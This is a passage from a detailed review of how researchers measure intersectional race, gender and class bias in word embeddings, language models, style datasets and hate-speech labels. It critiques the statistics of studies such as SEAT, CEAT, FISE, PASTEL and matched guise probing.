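For the sentences about Black and white women, only the effects for GloVe, InferSent and GenSen remained significant after correction for multiple tests. ELMo's effect of 0.52 was significant only before the correction, and the effects for GPT and BERT were slightly negative.

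The evidence for a double bind was weaker. After the correction, the only significant results were for competence in the neutral sentences. In those sentences, GloVe and GenSen linked women with incompetence whether or not engineering was mentioned, which is an ordinary gender stereotype rather than a double bind. With only eight names for each gender, even BERT's large effect of 1.17 was not significant after the correction. The name lists also did not vary race, so the test cannot show whether the results would differ between Black and white women engineers.

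May and colleagues caution strongly against concluding that newer encoders have largely lost these stereotypes, because SEAT can detect bias but cannot show that it is absent. When they used single words instead of sentences, the test found no significant link between flowers and pleasantness in ELMo, GPT or BERT, and a test that misses such an obvious association could easily miss a racial one.

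Near-identical tests also gave very different results. One test measures whether an encoder associates men with mathematics and women with the arts, and another replaces mathematics with science. GloVe had a p-value of about 0.00001 on the sentence version of both. GPT had 0.89 for mathematics and 0.0001 for science, while BERT had 0.00001 for mathematics and 0.14 for science. GPT is unlikely to have learned a stereotype about science but none about mathematics. May and colleagues suggest that the templates may carry more meaning than intended, or that cosine similarity may be a poor measure of similarity for these encoders. If cosine similarity is the problem, they say, the biases that SEAT finds may not carry over to applications.

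The templates also make differences look more certain than they are, because eight templates turn 15 names into 120 sentences without adding any names. This is probably part of the reason the sentence tests gave more significant results than the word tests, even though their effects tended to be smaller.

The angry Black woman test compares Black women with white women, so even a perfectly reliable version would measure only the simple effect of race among women and could not show whether race and gender interact. In the invented example, the racial gap among women was 0.08. If white men's names averaged 0.02 and Black men's names −0.06, the gap among men would also be 0.08 and the interaction would be zero. The model would then link Black names in general with unpleasant words, with no additional association for Black women.

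### Adding men's names

*Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (Tan and Celis, 2019) tests how strongly the names of Black women, Black men, white women and white men are associated with pleasant and unpleasant words. It reports the racial gap within each gender and the gender gap within each race. The paper also argues that the embedding of a whole sentence can hide a bias, so it runs a second test on the embedding of the name alone, as it appears in each sentence.

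The table gives the racial gap among women and among men. Positive numbers mean that white names lie closer to pleasant words.

| Model | Women, whole sentence | Men, whole sentence | Women, name in context | Men, name in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 1.35 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| BERT large | 0.00 | 1.05 | −0.12 | 0.43 |
| GPT | 0.44 | 0.79 | 1.45 | 1.11 |
| GPT-2, smaller version | −0.75 | 0.17 | 0.09 | −0.56 |
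| GPT-2, larger version | −0.75 | 0.21 | 0.41 | −0.49 |

BERT base has a larger racial gap among women on both measures, while BERT large has a larger one among men. In both versions of GPT-2, which gender has the larger gap depends on the type of embedding. Across every model and type of embedding in the study, including names in isolation, the gap is less favourable to Black names among women in eleven cases and among men in nine. That is about the split one would expect if race and gender did not interact consistently. Subtracting one effect size from another is also only a rough guide, because each has been divided by a different standard deviation. A proper test would compare the average association scores of all four groups.

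Tan and Celis nevertheless conclude that bias is worse for Black women than for people who share only one of their two disadvantaged identities. They found that, in all but one of the significant results, the effect was larger when white men were compared with Black women than when they were compared with Black men or white women. But Firm B would show the same pattern, even though its two biases simply added up. The finding therefore supports double jeopardy but does not show whether the biases interact. Tan and Celis call their work on interactions preliminary.

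The measurements were not very stable either. Across all the tests, contextual models showed a significant effect on the whole sentence, on the name in context, or on both in 93 cases, and the two measurements agreed in only 35 of them. The results also conflict with those from SEAT. For the large version of BERT, May and colleagues report an effect of −0.32 for the angry Black woman stereotype with names alone, while Tan and Celis report 1.69. The two teams presumably extracted the embeddings differently. If so, that choice matters more than most of the differences between models, because it turns a slightly reversed stereotype into an extremely strong one.

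### Whether Black women's names count as women's names

All of these tests use words for good or bad qualities. In *Unequal Representations*, Lepori (2020) tested the invisibility hypothesis more directly by checking which names lie near words for "woman" and which lie near words for "Black".

The method takes ten names from each of two groups and ten words for a concept, and records how similar every pair of these thirty items is. It then compares these similarities with two idealised patterns, giving a higher score for a closer match. In one, the concept words group with the first set of names and the second set is separate. In the other, they group with the second set.

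In GloVe, the pattern that grouped female words with white women's names scored 0.669, while the one that grouped them with Black women's names scored 0.091. Words for "Black" fitted Black men's names better than Black women's (0.298 against 0.174). BERT produced much smaller gaps in the same direction when the test used phrases such as "the Black woman" (0.110 against 0.050 for femaleness, and 0.289 against 0.253 for Blackness). Lepori reports that all the differences were highly significant, but the test drew 100 samples from the same short lists, so its p-values are weak evidence of how other names would score.

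In Lepori's preliminary check with white names, BERT grouped female words with women's names (0.373) and not with men's (0.020). With Black names, it grouped them more with men's names (0.323) than with women's (0.116). The gender gap reversed between races, so a change of scale would not remove the interaction. Lepori concluded that BERT's embeddings of Black women's names contain too little information to use, and dropped them from the main tests.

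Jiang and Fellbaum (2020) found something similar with a different method in *Interdependencies of Gender and Race in Contextualized Word Embeddings*. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, to BERT's embeddings of 13 names from each of the four groups. The direction of greatest variation separated Black names from white ones. The second separated white women's names from white men's, but the names of Black women and Black men overlapped.

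They then looked for a gender direction in the pronouns "he", "him", "she" and "her", which don't indicate race. White names and Black men's names lined up with the matching pronouns, but Black women's names fell near the middle. The direction that separated the pronouns had a cosine similarity of 0.50 with the main direction among white names, but −0.03 with the main direction among Black names. Two random directions in a 768-dimensional space like BERT's typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero, so −0.03 is what unrelated directions would be expected to produce.

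This is good evidence that BERT's representation of gender fits white names much better than Black ones, and it closely matches the invisibility hypothesis. It is weaker evidence that BERT has a separate representation of gender for Black names, because principal component analysis finds the direction of greatest variation, which among the Black names was clearly not gender. A method that searched specifically for gender might have found it in another direction.

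The rarity of some names in training text could explain much of the result. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had to leave out several African American names because the names hardly appeared in GloVe's training text. When a name is rare, a model has few examples from which to learn which group uses it. If rarity is the cause, training on more text that mentions Black women might fix the problem.

Names can also unintentionally introduce class differences into a test. Lepori cites research showing that how Black a name seems correlates with other factors, such as education. A gap between Emily and Latoya may therefore partly reflect class. Few association tests have varied class deliberately. One exception is *WordBias* (2021), an interactive tool for exploring older word embeddings. Its case study found biases against groups such as poor women and Black Muslim men.

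### Searching for stereotypes specific to Black women

A template test measures bias in one artificial context. *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases* (Guo and Caliskan, 2020) uses real sentences instead. Its Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) picks a random Reddit comment for each word on the lists, computes an effect size from the resulting embeddings, repeats this 10,000 times, and combines the results into a weighted average.

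Guo and Caliskan's main tests compared Black women's names with white men's, using stereotypes of each group as the attributes. The average effect was 1.24 for ELMo, 0.77 for BERT, 0.07 for GPT and 0.02 for GPT-2. They suggest that GPT-2 is the least biased because its embeddings depend most on context. But GPT-2 also had an effect of −0.27 on the test of musical instruments and weapons, which would mean that it associates weapons more with pleasantness. A more likely explanation is that the test works badly on GPT-2. Statistical significance does not help decide between these explanations, because with 10,000 samples even an effect of 0.02 is significant.

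They also report that intersectional biases are the strongest of all, but the tests aren't directly comparable. The race tests used general lists of pleasant and unpleasant words, while the intersectional tests used words chosen because they are stereotypes of the groups being tested. Comparing Black women with white men also changes race and gender together, so a large effect could come from two separate biases.

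A second method in the paper comes closer to measuring an interaction. It finds words that GloVe associates with Black women more than with other groups, then removes those also strongly associated with Black people in general or with women in general. The remaining words are *emergent* stereotypes, which are specific to the combination. For Black women these included "aggressive", "overweight" and "unfeminine", and for Mexican American women "feisty", "maids" and "sexy".

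The idea is sensible, but a cut-off cannot always distinguish an emergent stereotype from two ordinary ones added together. Suppose a word needs a score of 0.5 to count, and race and gender each contribute 0.3. The word would miss the cut-off for Black people and for women but score 0.6 for Black women, so the method would label it emergent.

The reported accuracy figures also do not show that the method works well. Guo and Caliskan checked their methods against 98 words, most of them stereotypes that people had listed in an earlier study. They report 84.7% accuracy in identifying the emergent stereotypes of Black women, against 9.2% by chance. The 9.2% appears to be the share of words that belong on the list (9 out of 98), while the accuracy figure also counts words that the method correctly rejected. Rejecting every word would have scored 90.8%. For Mexican American women, rejecting every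 word would have scored 93.9%, while the method scored 65.3%. The words it finds are still useful suggestions for further tests.

### Removing a "gender direction"

A popular way to reduce gender bias in embeddings assumes that gender lies along a single direction. The researcher estimates that direction, g, from pairs such as "he" and "she", scales it to length 1, and subtracts from each embedding v the part that lies along it:

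v′ = v − (v · g) g

If BERT encodes gender differently in Black and white names, removing the pronoun direction will not treat them equally. Removing one direction reduces another by a share equal to the square of their cosine similarity. By Jiang and Fellbaum's figures, removing the pronoun direction would remove about 25% of the main direction among white names but less than 0.1% among Black names. The main direction among Black names may not represent gender, as explained above, but the method would still leave most of any gender information in Black women's names in place. Jiang and Fellbaum conclude that such methods may give the least protection to the people who need it most.

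A single direction is not enough to capture even gender alone. *Is She Even Relevant?*, by Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), followed a Dutch version of BERT through its training and found gender information spread over many dimensions. Even in sentences where "she" was a plumber, the embedding of "plumber" often stayed on the male side. Kocadag, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings*, cite earlier work by Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showing that debiased words still cluster by gender. Tan and Celis give the example of "receptionist", which after debiasing may no longer lean towards "she" but still differs from "captain" as it did before.

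A stronger method trains a simple classifier to predict gender from the embeddings, removes the information that the classifier used, and repeats both steps. Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, found that this cut BERT's average SEAT effect for gender from 0.620 to 0.204. For race, the same method did not help and raised the average slightly, from 0.620 to 0.639.

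They also used StereoSet, a benchmark that measures how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to one that contradicts the stereotype. A model with no preference would score 50%. BERT's score for gender fell only from 60.3% to 57.3%. The method therefore removed less than a third of the gender bias measured by StereoSet, compared with two-thirds of the bias measured by SEAT.

Some recent work does try to debias combinations of race and gender. Kocadag and colleagues represent a Black woman by adding the embeddings of a word for "Black" and a word for "woman", or by placing the two side by side. Addition is convenient, but it rules out an interaction from the start:

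(Black + woman) − (Black + man) = woman − man

The difference between women and men is then the same for every race. This builds Firm B's additive assumption into the representation, and a debiasing method that starts from that assumption cannot remove a stereotype that applies only to Black women.

### Current embedding models

The encoders in these studies date from 2014 to 2019, and newer ones capture far more detail. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, tested how much gender information a current commercial model retains. They ran the résumés, essays, transcripts and recommendation letters from 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy through OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. A simple statistical model could then predict the applicants' gender from the embeddings with an AUC of 99.6%. Given a randomly chosen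 woman and man, it would rank the woman as more likely to be female 99.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

That is unsurprising for documents full of names and pronouns, and an embedding that lost this information would summarize the text poorly. More surprisingly, the AUC fell only to 81.2% after Isley and colleagues used language models to remove names, pronouns and other obvious signs of gender. Subtler patterns in the applications still revealed a good deal about gender, so deleting the name from a résumé does not make its embedding neutral.

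To find out whether this matters, they deliberately corrupted the data. Admissions staff had scored each application from 4 to 20. The researchers raised men's scores by b points on average, lowered women's by the same amount, and trained a model to predict the altered scores from the embeddings. They then changed the signs of gender in each application from female to male and measured how much the predicted score rose. The expected rise was

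−0.67 + 2b × 0.912

The 0.912 reflects how strongly the signs of gender affected the embedding's apparent gender when they were changed. If b is 1, men gain about 1.2 points for presenting as men. When b was 2.5, a policy of admitting the top 20% admitted almost no women.

With the original scores, the model slightly favoured women (−0.67), although Isley and colleagues found no sign that the admissions staff did. They think the embeddings missed some qualities that mattered for admission and were more common among women, so the model used gender as a substitute. When they replaced the embeddings with 396 specific measures, such as grades in particular courses and the strength of recommendations, the bias almost disappeared.

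They also point out a drawback of removing all gender information. If nothing in the embedding is related to gender, any selection based on the embedding must choose women and men in proportion to their numbers among the applicants. This penalises women if the female applicants are better qualified on average than the men.

The study did not test gender and race in combination, and its result may not extend to that case. A simple linear model with one direction for race and one for gender could learn to copy Firm B, which applied two separate penalties. It could not copy Firm A, which disproportionately rejected only Black women, unless the embeddings also had a direction that distinguished Black women from everyone else. Current embeddings contain so much detail that they may well have one. Researchers could check by training the same kind of model on scores that penalise only Black women.

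### Do association scores predict harm?

The best argument that association tests predict how systems built on these encoders behave is that associations in text often reflect something outside it. Guo and Caliskan cite a correlation of 0.90 between a test closely related to WEAT and the kind of facts that official statistics record, such as the share of women in an occupation. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues also ran WEAT on names from a well-known hiring experiment in which applicants with white names received about 50% more invitations to interview. GloVe placed the white names closer to pleasant words, with an effect of 1.50 or 1.28 depending on the word list. But Caliskan-Islam and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that pleasantness could stand in for an invitation. The result shows that GloVe's associations favor white names, as the employers did, but not that a hiring tool built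 on GloVe would do the same.

The admissions study shows why association scores can fail to predict a model's decisions. Those decisions depend on what information the embeddings contain and how the model learned to use it. An association score measures only whether names lie nearer to one particular list of words than to another. Embeddings could score zero on a test of career and family words and still encode every applicant's gender, which a model could use to penalise women. A strong association with "pleasant" might also not affect a model that learned to rank applicants by their grades.

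Different tests also give conflicting results about whether a given model is biased. Meade and colleagues found no significant gender effect in GPT-2 on any of six SEAT tests, yet on StereoSet it scored the stereotyped sentence higher 62.7% of the time, more often than BERT did. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022), CEAT was the only test of its kind to detect bias in RoBERTa, a later version of BERT. Tests with such inconsistent results are unlikely to match the harm a model causes in use.

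Jiang and Fellbaum would object that this sets the wrong standard, because a model that fails to recognise Black women as women is a problem even if no one loses a job because of it. The objection is fair for their own result, which describes what the model has failed to learn, but it is less convincing for an effect size that changes sign with the choice of embedding.

The intersectional association studies all measure only embeddings, so they cannot show whether a race-by-gender interaction in an encoder predicts one in the decisions of systems built on it. Testing this would require measuring both across many encoders and checking whether they correlate. Until someone does that, experiments that rank actual résumés with embedding models are a better guide to harm in hiring than any association score.

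## Class, race and gender in text corpora and style datasets

Encoders learn their associations from text that people wrote. Researchers can study which jobs and traits that text links with each group, or who wrote it and whether language tools treat some writers worse than others. Both kinds of study have included social class, which is mostly missing from the association tests.

### Sorting jobs and traits into quadrants

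Charlesworth and colleagues developed a procedure called Flexible Intersectional Stereotype Extraction (FISE), which sorts words along two group dimensions at a time. They mainly applied it to GloVe embeddings made from 840 billion words of web text. It has five steps:

1. Choose the words to sort, such as 143 occupations or 100 character traits (half of them positive and half negative). List words for each group, such as "rich", "wealthy" and "affluent".
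2. Average each trait's cosine similarity to all the words for a group.
3. Subtract the average for the opposite group, as WEAT does with its attribute lists. This gives each trait a class score ("rich" minus "poor"), a gender score and a race score.
4. Plot two of the scores against each other. Gender and race give four quadrants, and so do gender and class, or race and class.
5. Count the words in each quadrant and compare their qualities, such as how positive they are.

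If "loyal" leaned towards both men and white people, it would go in the white men's quadrant, however small either leaning was. The counts therefore show which way words lean but not how far. They also don't measure how often people write about a group, although Kellogg Insight's *The Stereotypes Lurking in Our Language* (2024), a business school's account of the study, describes them that way.

To check the method, Charlesworth and colleagues compared the occupation counts with 2022 figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

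| Quadrant | Occupations in labour data | Occupations in GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 48% | 59% |
| White women | 37% | 20% |
| Black men | 10% | 12% |
| Black women | 5% | 9% |

An occupation counted as white in the labour data only if the white share of its workers exceeded the Black share by more than 50 percentage points. A job that was 70% white and 25% Black would therefore count as Black.

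The paper reports no significant difference between the GloVe and labour data columns (p = 0.06). But its test statistic, 7.53, matches the result of treating the percentages as counts out of 100. With 143 occupations, the statistic would be about 10.8 and the p-value about 0.01, so the difference is significant. Most of it comes from white women, whose share of occupations in GloVe is little more than half their share in the labour data.

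GloVe also matched the labour data better than the paper suggests. The two put an occupation in the same quadrant 57% of the time for gender and race, 47% for gender and class, and 51% for race and class. The paper describes these rates as no better than chance, but its reported statistics are consistent with a 50% baseline. With four quadrants of these sizes, random placement would agree only about 37%, 27% and 37% of the time. Many of the mismatches were occupations near a quadrant boundary. For example, GloVe placed judges, accountants and bartenders with white men, when 55% to 59% of the people in those jobs were women. Among occupations that fell clearly in one quadrant, agreement rose to about 70%.

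### How many traits each group gets

No official statistics exist for traits, so the method's results for them can't be checked against any. In the main GloVe embeddings, 59% of traits fell in the white men's quadrant and 5% in the Black women's, which Charlesworth and colleagues describe as intersectional invisibility. Two separate biases, one by gender and one by race, would be enough to produce the 5%. Of all the traits, 35% leaned towards women and 11% towards Black people. If the two leanings were unrelated, about 4% of traits (0.35 × 0.11) would lean both ways, close to the actual 5%.

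The figure also depends heavily on the embeddings. Charlesworth and colleagues repeated the analysis with Wikipedia text, with another word-embedding method, fastText, and with three ways of extracting embeddings from BERT.

| Embeddings | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, web text | 59% | 30% | 6% | 5% |
| GloVe, Wikipedia | 46% | 21% | 10% | 23% |
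| fastText, Wikipedia | 40% | 24% | 15% | 21% |
| BERT, single words in a template | 26% | 61% | 7% | 6% |
| BERT, pooled words in a template | 35% | 56% | 2% | 7% |
| BERT, pooled words without a template | 27% | 45% | 9% | 19% |

Black men have the fewest traits in four of the six rows. White women have the most in all three BERT rows, so men dominate only in the older word embeddings. In both Wikipedia rows, men have more of the traits that lean white, and women have more of those that lean Black. The gender gap therefore changes direction with race in Wikipedia but not in the larger collection of web text.

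A more basic limitation of FISE as a test of intersectionality is that it builds the gender and race scores separately, so it never measures how close a trait is to "Black woman". For BERT, Charlesworth and colleagues put all the identities in one sentence, such as "This is a rich Black woman", but then averaged over the other identities to get a separate score for class, race and gender. A stereotype that applied only to Black women would mostly disappear in that averaging. Charlesworth and colleagues acknowledge that crossing separate axes may not suit theories in which combinations have effects of their own.

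### Class and the tone of traits

Charlesworth and colleagues compared tone after rescaling the scores so that each quadrant had a similar number of traits. Tone differed far more by class than by race or gender. Of the traits linked with rich white people, 78% were positive, compared with 26% for poor white people, 69% for rich Black people and 21% for poor Black people. The class gap was 52 points among white people and 48 among Black people, so class and race barely interacted. The gap between white men (56% positive) and Black women (48%) was only 8 points.

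Of the traits linked with rich women, 78% were positive, compared with 70% for rich men, 18% for poor women and 28% for poor men. Women did better than men among the rich and worse among the poor, an interaction of 18 percentage points. But each of the four groups had only 22 to 30 traits, so the interaction has a standard error of about 17 points and could easily be due to chance. A longer list of traits would help test this.

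Some of the better evidence for an interaction in text comes from historical documents. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) includes a study of such documents that found conventional gender bias only in descriptions of white people. Embeddings made from old, badly scanned text can be unstable, and the study found that the more stable ones suited its documents less well. *A Preliminary Framework for Intersectionality in ML Pipelines* (2025) describes a similar analysis of narratives from the nineteenth-century US South. The groups were separated by race in cultural and economic matters and by gender in domestic ones, and the texts gave Black men more authority than white women. Which identity matters can therefore depend on the subject, much as the lens theory predicts for people.

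### Writers who describe the same pictures

Women and men often write about different things, so a classifier that tells their texts apart may have learned topics instead of style. Kang, Gangal and Hovy (2019), in *(Male, Bachelor) and (Female, Ph.D) have different connotations*, tried to keep the topic constant. They recruited 501 people through Amazon's crowdsourcing site and asked for their gender, age, ethnicity, country, education and politics. Each person then saw sets of five photographs, with a few keywords for each photograph, and wrote a five-sentence story about each set.

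Kang and colleagues chose this design after a trial in which people who saw a sentence to reword mostly copied it, and people who saw a single picture wrote about too many different things. Photographs with keywords kept the meaning fairly stable while leaving room for style. The resulting dataset, PASTEL, has 41,550 sentences in 8,310 stories. The instructions told people to reflect their own persona in their writing, which may have led some to exaggerate it.

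The team trained classifiers to predict one attribute while holding others fixed, such as gender among left-wing people aged 18 to 24 with a bachelor's degree. Gender was easier to predict than age or education. Words such as "happy" and "day" indicated female writers, while proper nouns and adjectives indicated male writers.

*Style is NOT a single variable* (Kang and Hovy, 2019) reports how well classifiers predict gender, education and ethnicity from single sentences, without holding other attributes fixed. The scores are F1 averaged over all categories. F1 combines how many members of a category a classifier finds with how often its guesses for that category are right. BERT scored 47.7 for gender, against 25.7 for always guessing "female". It scored 24.6 for education and 24.4 for ethnicity, against 4.7 and 8.5 for always guessing the largest category. The gender score is better than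 it looks because the average includes a third category, "other", which contained very few people. If BERT never identified them, its average for women and men alone was about 72.

Even these scores may be too high. PASTEL has about 83 sentences per writer, and Kang and colleagues split the data at random into training and test sets. Many writers must therefore appear in both, and a classifier could score well by recognising individual writers instead of groups.

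### How few Black men are left

PASTEL seems ideal for intersectional questions because it records so many attributes for each writer. By Kang and Hovy's figures, 61.2% of its sentences come from women and 38.0% from men. Only 5.5% come from people in the category "African", and 30.6% from people whose highest qualification is a bachelor's degree. If these attributes were unrelated, the dataset would contain

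Black men: 41,550 × 0.055 × 0.380 ≈ 868 sentences

Black men with a bachelor's degree: 868 × 0.306 ≈ 266 sentences

The same calculation gives about 5,880 sentences by white women with a bachelor's degree, 22 times as many. At 83 sentences per writer, the 266 sentences would come from about three people, so any pattern in them might just be how those three people write. A test set with a tenth of the data would hold about 27 of the 266.

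The true number could be much higher or lower, because the attributes are clearly related. Among right-wing men aged 18 to 24, for example, Kang and colleagues count 206 stories by those with no degree and 11 by those with a bachelor's. They count none by left-wing men aged 35 to 44 without a degree. PASTEL is still useful for studying gender among white Americans, but it can't show whether gender affects writing differently among Black people with the same education.

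Other datasets were designed with fairness in mind. *Constructing a Testbed for Psychometric Natural Language Processing* (2020) describes one that records each writer's gender, race, education and income. *Benchmarking Intersectional Biases in NLP* (Lalor, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reports that biases in language models are often larger for combinations of such attributes than for single ones.

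*Benchmarking Sociolinguistic Diversity in Swahili NLP* (2025) reports the same for Swahili. It measures disparate impact, the ratio between two groups' rates of a given prediction, where 1 means the rates are equal. When a multilingual version of BERT predicted people's anxiety from their writing, the ratio was about 0.83 for single attributes and below 0.72 for combinations of tribe, gender, age, education and income.

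That decline can occur without an interaction between attributes. If one attribute gives a ratio of 0.83 and four more each multiply it by 0.96, the ratio falls to about 0.70. Chance gaps between smaller groups can lower it further.

### Education as a stand-in for class

PASTEL has no measure of class, so education is the closest substitute. It has some merit because education leads to better-paid and more prestigious jobs, but about a quarter of the stories in PASTEL's demographic table come from people aged 18 to 24, many of whom may not have finished their education. A student from a rich family and a warehouse worker of the same age could both be recorded as "no degree".

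In *Impoverished Language Technology*, Cercas Curry, Talat and Hovy (2024) searched the main archive of language-processing research for papers on class. They found 78 with relevant terms in the title or abstract, but only about 20 did more than mention the subject. Nine measured income and five measured education, often as averages for a whole area, and one used restaurant prices.

No single measure fully captures class. Feminist scholars have criticised the use of income and occupation because many societies expect women to keep house, so a woman's own earnings can be a poor indicator of her class. A measure that is less accurate for women can create a false interaction between gender and class, which is a particular problem for intersectional work. Cercas Curry and colleagues recommend collecting several objective measures where possible, or at least asking people to place themselves on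 a ten-step social ladder.

Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2025), in *The AI Gap*, used that ladder in a survey of 1,000 people in Britain and the United States and collected 6,482 prompts that people had sent to chatbots. People on the bottom three steps wrote an average of 27 words per prompt, compared with 18 for people on the top three. A simple classifier that predicted class from the words in a prompt scored 39, compared with 25 for always guessing the largest class, so the words in a prompt are only a weak indicator of class.

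### How language tools handle class

In *Classist Tools*, Cercas Curry, Talat and colleagues (2024) tested language tools on about 95,000 lines of dialogue from 19 television shows and films. They labelled each show or film by the class, race and region of its main characters, which avoided collecting private information about real people. Three speech recognisers made fewer errors on shows about white and higher-class characters.

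The team also measured perplexity, which is high when a language model gives a text a low probability. A perplexity of 300 means the model was as uncertain about each next word, or piece of a word, as if it were choosing among 300 equally likely ones. The paper gives averages by race and class for the American shows, including these four.

| Main characters | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Lower class | 328.8 | 275.3 |
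| Middle and upper class | 259.7 | 205.6 |

The class gap is 69 points among Black characters and 70 among white ones. Race and class both matter, and their effects add up, as the two biases did at Firm B. Measured as a ratio, the class gap is slightly larger among white characters (1.34) than among Black characters (1.27).

This result is unreliable. The middle- and upper-class Black characters all come from *The Fresh Prince of Bel-Air* and the corresponding white ones from *Sex and the City*, and the two shows differ in much besides race, including the gender of the main characters. The pattern also fails at the top of the scale, because *Arrested Development*, about a rich white family, averaged 302, higher than the shows about lower-class white characters.

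Errors are easier to see in tools that correct grammar. One tool changed "off the skag" in *Trainspotting*, where "skag" is Scottish slang for heroin, to "off the grid". Cercas Curry and colleagues conclude that such tools correct lower-class characters' lines more often. However, they compare the numbers of corrected lines, and the lower-class American shows supplied more than twice as many lines as the upper-class ones. Comparing the share of lines that each tool corrected would be fairer.

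The researchers left out gender because they did not think their data could support the analysis. Their starting list of the 250 highest-rated series included none about lower-class women, and they still considered the data inadequate after adding *Pose* and *Derry Girls*. Intersectional invisibility predicts this kind of gap, which here kept them from measuring gender bias.

More recent models still reproduce class differences in style poorly. Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?*, gave GPT-5 and three open models the first 25 words of Reddit posts and YouTube captions and asked them to continue the text. The models adapted only slightly to the writers' style, and often exaggerated class differences when the prompt stated the writer's class. Preliminary tests with longer passages suggested that they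 matched upper-class style better than lower-class style. But the team inferred class from subject matter, such as poverty and frugality for the lower class and golf and sailing for the upper class. The two sets of Reddit posts also differed in reading difficulty by only about a seventh of a school year on one standard scale.

### Who gets labelled hateful

Bias can also enter a system through the labels people give to text. Companies train abuse-detection software on posts that human annotators have marked as hateful, offensive or harmless. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) found that, in almost every case, classifiers trained on such data flagged tweets in language associated with Black Americans more often than other tweets.

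In *Intersectional Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Datasets*, Kim, Ortiz and colleagues (2020) tested whether racial bias in labelling varies by gender, using about 92,000 tweets from the public Founta dataset. Tweets in African American English were up to 3.7 times as likely as other tweets to be labelled "abusive", with little difference between women and men. Tweets the team attributed to Black men were up to 77% more likely to be labelled "hateful", while those attributed to Black women were only slightly more likely than white women's to be. This fits the subordinate male target hypothesis, which holds that men in subordinate groups face more discrimination than women in those groups.

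Maronikolakis, Baader and Schütze (2022), in *Analyzing Hate Speech Data along Racial, Gender and Intersectional Axes*, extended the analysis to two more datasets. They give figures for all four groups, so readers can calculate the interaction. In the table, "men" and "women" refer to tweets that a classifier attributed to men and women.

| Dataset and label | SAE, men | SAE, women | AAE, men | AAE, women |
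|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hateful | 5.5% | 2.4% | 27.9% | 8.8% |
| Founta, offensive | 7.6% | 11.4% | 53.8% | 69.4% |
| Davidson, hateful | 3.6% | 2.3% | 6.8% | 5.2% |
| Davidson, offensive | 19.4% | 47.8% | 88.5% | 88.0% |
| HateXplain, hateful | 34.4% | 16.0% | 19.4% | 5.6% |
| HateXplain, offensive | 24.0% | 25.1% | 21.3% | 50.0% |

In Founta, men's tweets were 19.1 points more likely than women's to be labelled hateful in AAE and 3.1 points more likely in SAE. The gender gap is therefore 16 points larger in AAE, far more than chance would produce, and it is also larger as a ratio. This result does not replicate in the other datasets. In Davidson, the gap differs by only 0.3 points between the dialects. In HateXplain, the gap is smaller in AAE than in SAE in points but larger as a ratio.

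In the Founta dataset, annotators marked most AAE tweets by both men (82%) and women (78%) as either hateful or offensive, but men more often got the harsher label, hateful. In HateXplain, women's tweets were flagged more often than men's in AAE (56% against 41%) and less often in SAE (41% against 58%). The gender gap therefore reverses between dialects, although the AAE figures rest on fewer than 500 tweets.

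The biggest weakness of both studies is that the researchers didn't know who wrote the tweets, so they inferred race from dialect and gender from wording. Kim and colleagues' gender classifier was about 70% accurate, and they warn that such errors could affect the 77% figure. Maronikolakis and colleagues' classifier assigned a gender only when its confidence was high enough, and those assignments were right a little under 80% of the time.

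Random classifier errors would usually make a real gender gap look smaller, but these errors may not be random, because the classifiers use the same words that the annotators judged. Suppose that women and men each wrote 1,000 AAE tweets, and that 15% of each group's tweets were hateful. If the classifier attributed 70% of hateful tweets and half of all other tweets to men, regardless of who wrote them, the measured rates would be 19.8% for men and 9.6% for women. If only 4% of SAE tweets were hateful, the same error would give 5.5% for men and 2.4% for women, the same as the SAE figures in Founta. The interaction would then appear to be 7 points when the true value was zero. Such an error could explain a good part of the 16 points, though probably not all of them.

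A high rate of hateful labels also doesn't prove that the annotators were biased, since the tweets differed in content as well as dialect. Models learn the pattern whatever its cause. Maronikolakis and colleagues trained BERT on part of the Davidson data and found that it labelled 94% of AAE tweets offensive. Training it on equal numbers of AAE and SAE tweets, and of women's and men's tweets, narrowed the gender gap among SAE tweets, but the model still labelled 95% of AAE tweets offensive. Balancing the number of examples cannot correct their labels. Kim and colleagues suggest an experiment that varies the language features directly to see how the labels change.

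## Experiments that change only the dialect

In the experiment that Kim and colleagues suggested, a researcher writes the same message in two dialects, shows both versions to a model and compares the responses. If both versions have the same meaning, any difference in the responses must come from the dialect.

Linguists have tested people this way since the 1960s. In the *matched guise* technique, listeners hear the same passage in different accents or dialects and rate each speaker's character. They think they are judging different people, although one person may have made all the recordings.

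### Matched guise probing

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, turned the technique into a test for language models, which they called matched guise probing. It has four steps:

1. Take a text in AAE and a version of it in SAE, such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy".
2. Put each version into the same unfinished sentence, such as: A person who says "…" tends to be
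3. Record the probability that the model gives to each possible next word, such as "lazy" or "intelligent".
4. Compare the two probabilities for each word, and average over many pairs of texts:

association with AAE = average of log( P(word | AAE text) / P(word | SAE text) )

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.004 after the AAE text and 0.002 after the SAE text, the ratio is 2 and its logarithm is about 0.69. A score of zero means the dialect made no difference to the word's probability.

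The team used 2,019 tweets in AAE with SAE translations. They also used a second set of tweets that were not translations of each other, because people who speak different dialects often write about different things. They tested twelve versions of five models, the newest of which was GPT-4 from 2023, so the results describe older models.

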